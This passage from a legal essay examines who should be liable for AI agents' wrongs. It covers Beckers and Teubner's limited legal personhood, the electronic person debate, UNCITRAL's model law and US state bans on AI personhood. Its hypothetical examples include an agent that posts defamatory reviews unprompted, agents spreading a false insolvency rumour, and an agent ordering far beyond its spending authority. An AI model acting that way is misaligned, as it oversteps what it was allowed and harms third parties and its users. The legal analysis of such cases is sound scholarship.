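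Control over an AI agent is usually split between its user and its developer. The agency decides which texts the translation agent gets, how much checking to do and whether the client can do without a human translator, so only the agency could have ordered a second check of the deadlines. The developer decides how the agent chooses its words and is the only one who can make the mistake rarer for all customers at once. Holding only the agency liable still gives the developer some reason to improve the agent, since agencies will avoid software that repeatedly exposes them to claims. This works tolerably between businesses that compare products, buy insurance and negotiate warranties.

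The user's exclusive liability looks stranger beside Beckers and Teubner's treatment of hybrids, where the producer normally pays first and then recovers from the other participants according to how much each controlled and profited from the association. Control and profit would usually count against the producer of a single agent too. Beckers and Teubner leave that producer out because they see digital assistance as a relation between two parties, the user and the algorithm. This describes the delegation but omits the company that built the algorithm and may still be running it.

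Wagner accepts that things would change if robots were "unbundled", so that victims faced separate makers of hardware and software. In that case he sees some use for a single party whom victims can sue, with insurers then pursuing whoever was responsible. Many AI agents are now unbundled in a similar way, because one company trains the model and another builds the application. This is a reason to give victims a single defendant, but it doesn't show that the defendant should be the user or that the user should ultimately bear the cost.

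### When the user is a consumer

The rule fits worst when a consumer uses a large company's agent. A woman might ask such an agent to get her money back from a plumber, and the agent might, without being told to, post reviews accusing him of theft. Because she delegated the task, she alone would pay for the damage to his business. Yet the company chose the model, wrote instructions she cannot see, and may have changed both the night before. It also handles enough requests to notice a pattern of such harm and insure against it.

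Equal treatment also weighs against holding her liable. If she had hired a debt-collection firm and its employee had posted the reviews, the plumber could normally sue the firm. English law does not usually make customers vicariously liable for independent contractors, and section 831 generally does not cover independent businesses that organise their own work. A consumer's relationship with a commercial AI service seems much closer to hiring an independent firm than to employing someone.

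Beckers and Teubner treat the "user/operator" as one party. This fits Tyndaris, which both ran K1 and used it to serve a client. In the plumber's case, the woman is the user and the company is the operator. Bertolini's 2025 proposal for high-risk systems would hold liable whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it. If it were extended to agents of this kind, the company would be liable. California's 2025 statute does not settle which of the two is liable. The plumber cannot claim under the new EU product liability directive because his loss is financial.

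It would be better to treat the company as the principal towards strangers, while the consumer stays liable for her own carelessness, such as telling the agent to do whatever it took. The company would also be a principal towards her. If the agent books the wrong flight, it has failed to perform the service the company promised her, and the argument from section 278 then supports her claim. This keeps most of Beckers and Teubner's rule, changing only who counts as having delegated the task.

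### Where vicarious liability ends

All of this applies only if a court can attribute a decision to an algorithm. If Mattes was right about K1, its signals and Tyndaris's choices may have been too closely connected for a court to do that, in which case Beckers and Teubner's rule for hybrids would apply instead.

The line between single agents and crowds is harder to draw when one company runs many agents. Suppose a retailer has 500 sales agents that can exchange messages, and together they spread a false rumour that a rival is insolvent. The agents behave like a crowd, and a court could hardly single out one whose decision caused the harm. But the retailer gave all of them their tasks. A court can hold an employer liable when one of its employees clearly committed the wrong, even if nobody can tell which one. By the same reasoning, vicarious liability seems to fit better here than a fund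 that the whole industry pays for. If the rumour had emerged from the agents of fifty retailers, the rival could not identify a single responsible principal, and the fund would make more sense.

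## Limited legal personhood and the dispute over electronic persons

A user can answer for an algorithm's wrong only if the law accepts that the algorithm committed one. Most German lawyers reject this because software has no legal capacity. Beckers and Teubner would therefore give the algorithm a small amount of it. Their limited legal personhood, or partial legal capacity, consists of three capacities:

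1. The algorithm can conclude contracts in its principal's name.
2. It can perform its principal's contractual duties, and so can also breach them.
3. It can commit a wrong against someone who has no contract with the principal, and the principal answers for it.

Under limited legal personhood, the algorithm still owns no property, makes no contracts for itself and pays no damages. If a purchasing algorithm orders pumps for a factory, the factory gets the pumps and owes the price. A company's legal personality normally protects its shareholders, who risk only what they invested. Limited personhood doesn't protect the user this way, because the user alone pays for the algorithm's wrongs. García-Micó quotes both "limited legal personhood" and "capacity" from the English book as names for this status. "Capacity" seems the better word, since the algorithm lacks almost everything people associate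 with being a person.

### How an algorithm would make a contract

In German law, a contract normally consists of an offer and an acceptance, each a declaration by which somebody intends to bind themselves. Such an intention is hard to find in software. The prevailing German view avoids the problem by treating the declaration as the user's. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction when the agent itself decided on the contract, in which case the user may never have heard of the other party.

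Teubner would treat the agent as the factory's representative instead. With invented figures, the contract would come about like this:

1. The factory authorises the agent to buy pumps for up to €50,000.
2. The agent compares offers and sends a supplier an order in the factory's name.
3. A court asks whether the supplier could reasonably take the message as a binding order.
4. It then asks whether the sender should have realised this, as Teubner thinks software can.
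5. If both answers are yes, the order is the agent's own declaration. Because the agent acted in the factory's name and within its authority, the contract binds the factory and the supplier.

Steps 3 and 4 replace the missing intention. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted this objective test for people in a 1984 case. A savings bank had sent a letter that read like a guarantee, although the bank had not meant to give one.

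Auer considers Teubner's argument circular. The rules on representatives can extend to software only if what the software does resembles a representative's own declaration, including the awareness of making one. Auer accuses Teubner of assuming that the rules should apply and then inventing the software's awareness to make them fit. Auer adds that the objective test does not establish a social norm of treating a program's output as the program's own declaration.

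The second point is hard to answer. The supplier in step 3 presumably thinks it has an order from the factory. The test explains why the order is binding, but it does not show that the agent made it. A court can apply the test just as well to the factory, which should realise that suppliers will treat a purchasing agent's orders as binding when it connects the agent to them. The test therefore makes it unnecessary to give software a declaration of its own, even though it is Teubner's best tool for doing so.

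Treating the agent as a representative also causes trouble if the agent orders pumps for €500,000. A principal is not normally bound by a contract outside its representative's authority, although courts make exceptions if the principal created the appearance of authority. German law gives the supplier a claim against the representative instead. But the agent owns nothing, so the supplier may have no contract and no one to sue. Beckers and Teubner's 2023 article does not deal with this case.

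The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, chose a simpler solution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with it describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters even avoided the word "decision" for what such systems produce. Under the model law:

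- A contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it.
- The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions between them.
- Without such an agreement, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
- An action still belongs to that person if its outcome was unexpected.

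The €500,000 order therefore counts as the factory's. An optional article would protect the factory if it could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the factory didn't expect it. A supplier used to orders of a few thousand euros might well have to check with the factory before shipping. This divides the risk better than a claim against a program with no assets. Businesses may also settle such matters in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, though the European Law Institute had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

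The law can therefore do without the first of the three capacities. The other two are harder to replace, because the model law leaves liability to other rules. If a translation agency's AI agent mistranslates a deadline, a court can attribute the error to the agency, but German contract law still excuses an agency that proves it was not at fault. The model law provides that nobody escapes the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because they used an automated system, but this doesn't help the client much, since the agency would argue that it had taken care.

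### The electronic person

The European Parliament went much further than Beckers and Teubner in a resolution of 16 February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider whether at least the most advanced robots should eventually become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause. Critics of the idea sent the Commission an open letter in 2018. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the Commission had appointed, called the proposal "highly controversial" and found legal personality unnecessary for liability. Parliament itself took the same view in a resolution of October 2020.

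The experts' main practical objection was that a self-driving car liable for its own accidents could not compensate victims unless somebody insured it or gave it assets. If the assets were too small, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car, as creditors sometimes sue the owners of a company without assets. If the assets were large enough to pay what victims can already claim, the car's legal personality would be a mere formality. The experts also considered a legal personality made up only of duties, and thought it useless because a debtor without assets cannot pay.

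These objections do not apply to limited personhood, because the algorithm is never the debtor. Beckers and Teubner also reject the electronic person, but for a different reason. They think full status makes sense only for algorithms that act in their own interest, which they treat as a possible future development. A purchasing agent does not meet this condition, because it works for the factory, which keeps the savings.

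This line will not always be easy to draw. A program might trade with money in its own account, pay for its own servers and have no owner whom anyone can find. Nobody would have delegated a task to it in any useful sense, so there would be no principal to hold vicariously liable. Its account might be the only source of compensation. The electronic person makes more sense in such a case than the experts' example of the car suggests, although a law that let courts seize the account would also give victims access to the money.

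In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, the German law professor Schirmer proposes almost the same status as Beckers and Teubner but starts from a worry about morality. Schirmer fears a "humanization trap": once the law calls something a person, people presume that it has a person's rights, and lawmakers must justify every right they withhold, such as worker protection for a robot. Partial legal capacity reverses this burden because a system starts with no legal capacities and is given only those its function requires.

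German law already gives limited legal capacity to a company awaiting registration. The company can make the sales and employment contracts it needs to get started, but it cannot do anything that requires registration. Schirmer sees present autonomous systems as "sophisticated servants" that act on somebody else's behalf, and therefore thinks they need only the capacities of a servant.

The two proposals differ mostly in the strength of their claims. Teubner holds that the law is "required" to grant capacity once people delegate decisions under uncertainty to software. Schirmer offers limited capacity as a cautious interim solution to gain time, and admits that it may not be the best one. Schirmer's position is easier to defend because it needs no theory of when software becomes a social actor. But a limited status may later expand. American courts gradually extended constitutional rights,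 including free speech, to business corporations, which began as statutory entities with narrow purposes.

### Whether vicarious liability needs a legal person

Beckers and Teubner argue on conceptual grounds against those who think any such status is unnecessary. A principal-agent relation needs two parties who can act, so a law that makes the user liable as principal must recognise the algorithm as an agent, at least to that extent. Discussing K1, they call legal capacity "mandatory" for this kind of liability.

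The 2019 expert group nonetheless recommended much the same liability without the legal capacity. An operator that uses autonomous technology where it could have used a human helper would be liable as if the technology were that helper. The experts would extend each country's existing rules on helpers, either directly or by analogy. In their example, a hospital that met all its duties should still be liable when a surgical robot harms a patient in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

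The experts also showed how a court could find that the robot had done something wrong. A cut twice as long as a human surgeon's would be enough. They would apply the human standard until machines prevent harm better than people do, and then compare the machine with other technology that the operator could have been expected to use. They discussed this standard at some length but reached no final conclusion. The difficulty is choosing the right comparison, and declaring the robot a legal person would not make that easier.

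Roman law is another counterexample. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that Roman slaves had no legal personhood, yet their masters were liable for their business dealings. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable in full. If the slave was managing a fund that the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to its value. Nobody doubted that slaves, as human beings, could act, so the example shows that the ability to act can exist without legal capacity. Beckers and Teubner treat the two as if one led to the other.

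Beckers and Teubner are right about the ability to act, because a court cannot hold a hospital vicariously liable for a robot without treating something the robot did as a wrong. But it doesn't follow that the robot must have legal capacity. A legislature could extend section 278 of the German Civil Code, the rule on contractual helpers, to autonomous software. Beckers and Teubner might reply that this is limited legal capacity under another name. If so, their disagreement with the expert group is largely about terminology, and the group's terminology has fewer unwanted associations.

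Auer would reject the analogy too. The rules on representatives and helpers work partly through incentives, since a representative who exceeds their authority risks having to pay, and a careless helper risks a claim from the principal. Software does not fear liability, so Auer thinks it would be more efficient to program an agent to stay within its authority from the start. Auer sees no sense in asking whether the law treats human and digital helpers equally if the threat of liability cannot influence the digital ones.

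Auer is right that threatening software with a lawsuit is pointless, but German law doesn't make a principal's liability depend on the helper's fear of paying. A sixteen-year-old can act as someone's agent and doesn't have to pay for exceeding that authority unless a parent agreed to the role. German employees normally owe their employer nothing for a very minor lapse. In both cases it still makes sense to bind the principal or make it pay, because the principal chose the helper and decides what to entrust to it. Similarly, a factory that pays for its software agent's mistakes has good reason to set a spending limit or buy better software.

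The advice to program agents properly also assumes that developers can guarantee obedience, which they cannot do for agents built on language models. If they could, little autonomy risk would remain.

### Courts, legislatures and newer proposals

Beckers and Teubner believe that courts could grant partial legal capacity without waiting for a statute, as they have done for some associations of people. The best-known German example is probably the civil-law partnership. The Federal Court of Justice recognised its legal capacity in 2001, more than twenty years before a statute that did the same came into force.

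The precedent shows that German courts have the power to recognise a new kind of legal subject, but it is less helpful on whether they should do so for software. A partnership has property, and its partners are people who chose to do business together. Recognising it gave its creditors one more party to sue, whereas recognising software would in effect impose a new liability on the user. The ruling would normally cover harm that had already happened, so users would learn of the liability too late to insure against it. A statute could avoid this by setting a starting date. An analogy to section 278 would have the same drawback if a court introduced it, but it would not require a new kind of legal subject.

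In parts of the United States, courts can no longer choose whether to recognize AI as a legal person. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws that deny AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that Tennessee's legislature had passed a similar bill. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the measures the governor signed, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June.

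These laws partly rest on a concern that Beckers and Teubner share. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, the lawmaker, Maynard, says companies should not be able to blame a car accident on the AI. This is a sensible objection to an electronic person that pays its own damages. Limited personhood would have the opposite effect, because the company would be liable precisely when its AI had done wrong. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from personhood and also declare them nonsentient, but the status Beckers and Teubner propose does not depend on sentience.

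The choice of name has practical consequences. Idaho's statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and makes no exception for a limited kind. An Idaho court could hardly adopt Beckers and Teubner's proposal as they describe it. It would have more room to make a company liable for its software by analogy with an employee, since the software would receive no status. The Regulatory Review criticises such bans as premature, too categorical and permanent. The last criticism goes a little too far, since a legislature can repeal its own statute.

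England and Wales have left the question open, and the Law Commission's July 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, proposes no reforms. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* quotes the commission's view that it is "not clear presently" whether any AI system is advanced enough for legal personality, though lawmakers are likely to consider the option more often if the technology progresses quickly. The commission mentions two possible benefits, filling liability gaps and, according to the law firm Wiggin, encouraging innovation. The second presumably depends on shielding developers or users from claims, which limited personhood would not do. Beckers and Teubner would also disagree that a system must first become sufficiently advanced. They think its eligibility depends on the task people have given it, and that K1 already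 qualified in 2018.

Newer academic work is divided. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue that the law will become incoherent if it goes on treating every AI system as an object, for instance when people want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance. They distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates to organise relations between people, from human beings, whom it recognises as persons because of what they are. Limited personhood is of the fictional kind, so a court could grant it without deciding anything about a machine's dignity. But they think the law can probably handle today's difficult liability cases while still treating AI as an object, so their argument about later systems gives Beckers and Teubner little support on liability now.

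Mukherjee and Chang want to improve liability without giving AI any legal status. They propose that courts examine how an AI system works for evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then map how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users.

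This might help with wrongs such as deceit, which a "reasonable algorithm" standard cannot cover. It would also include the developer, whom Beckers and Teubner leave to product liability. But the method is for identifying human fault. If the translation agency and the developer of its AI agent both took proper care, the map should show that nobody was to blame, and the client would still bear the loss.
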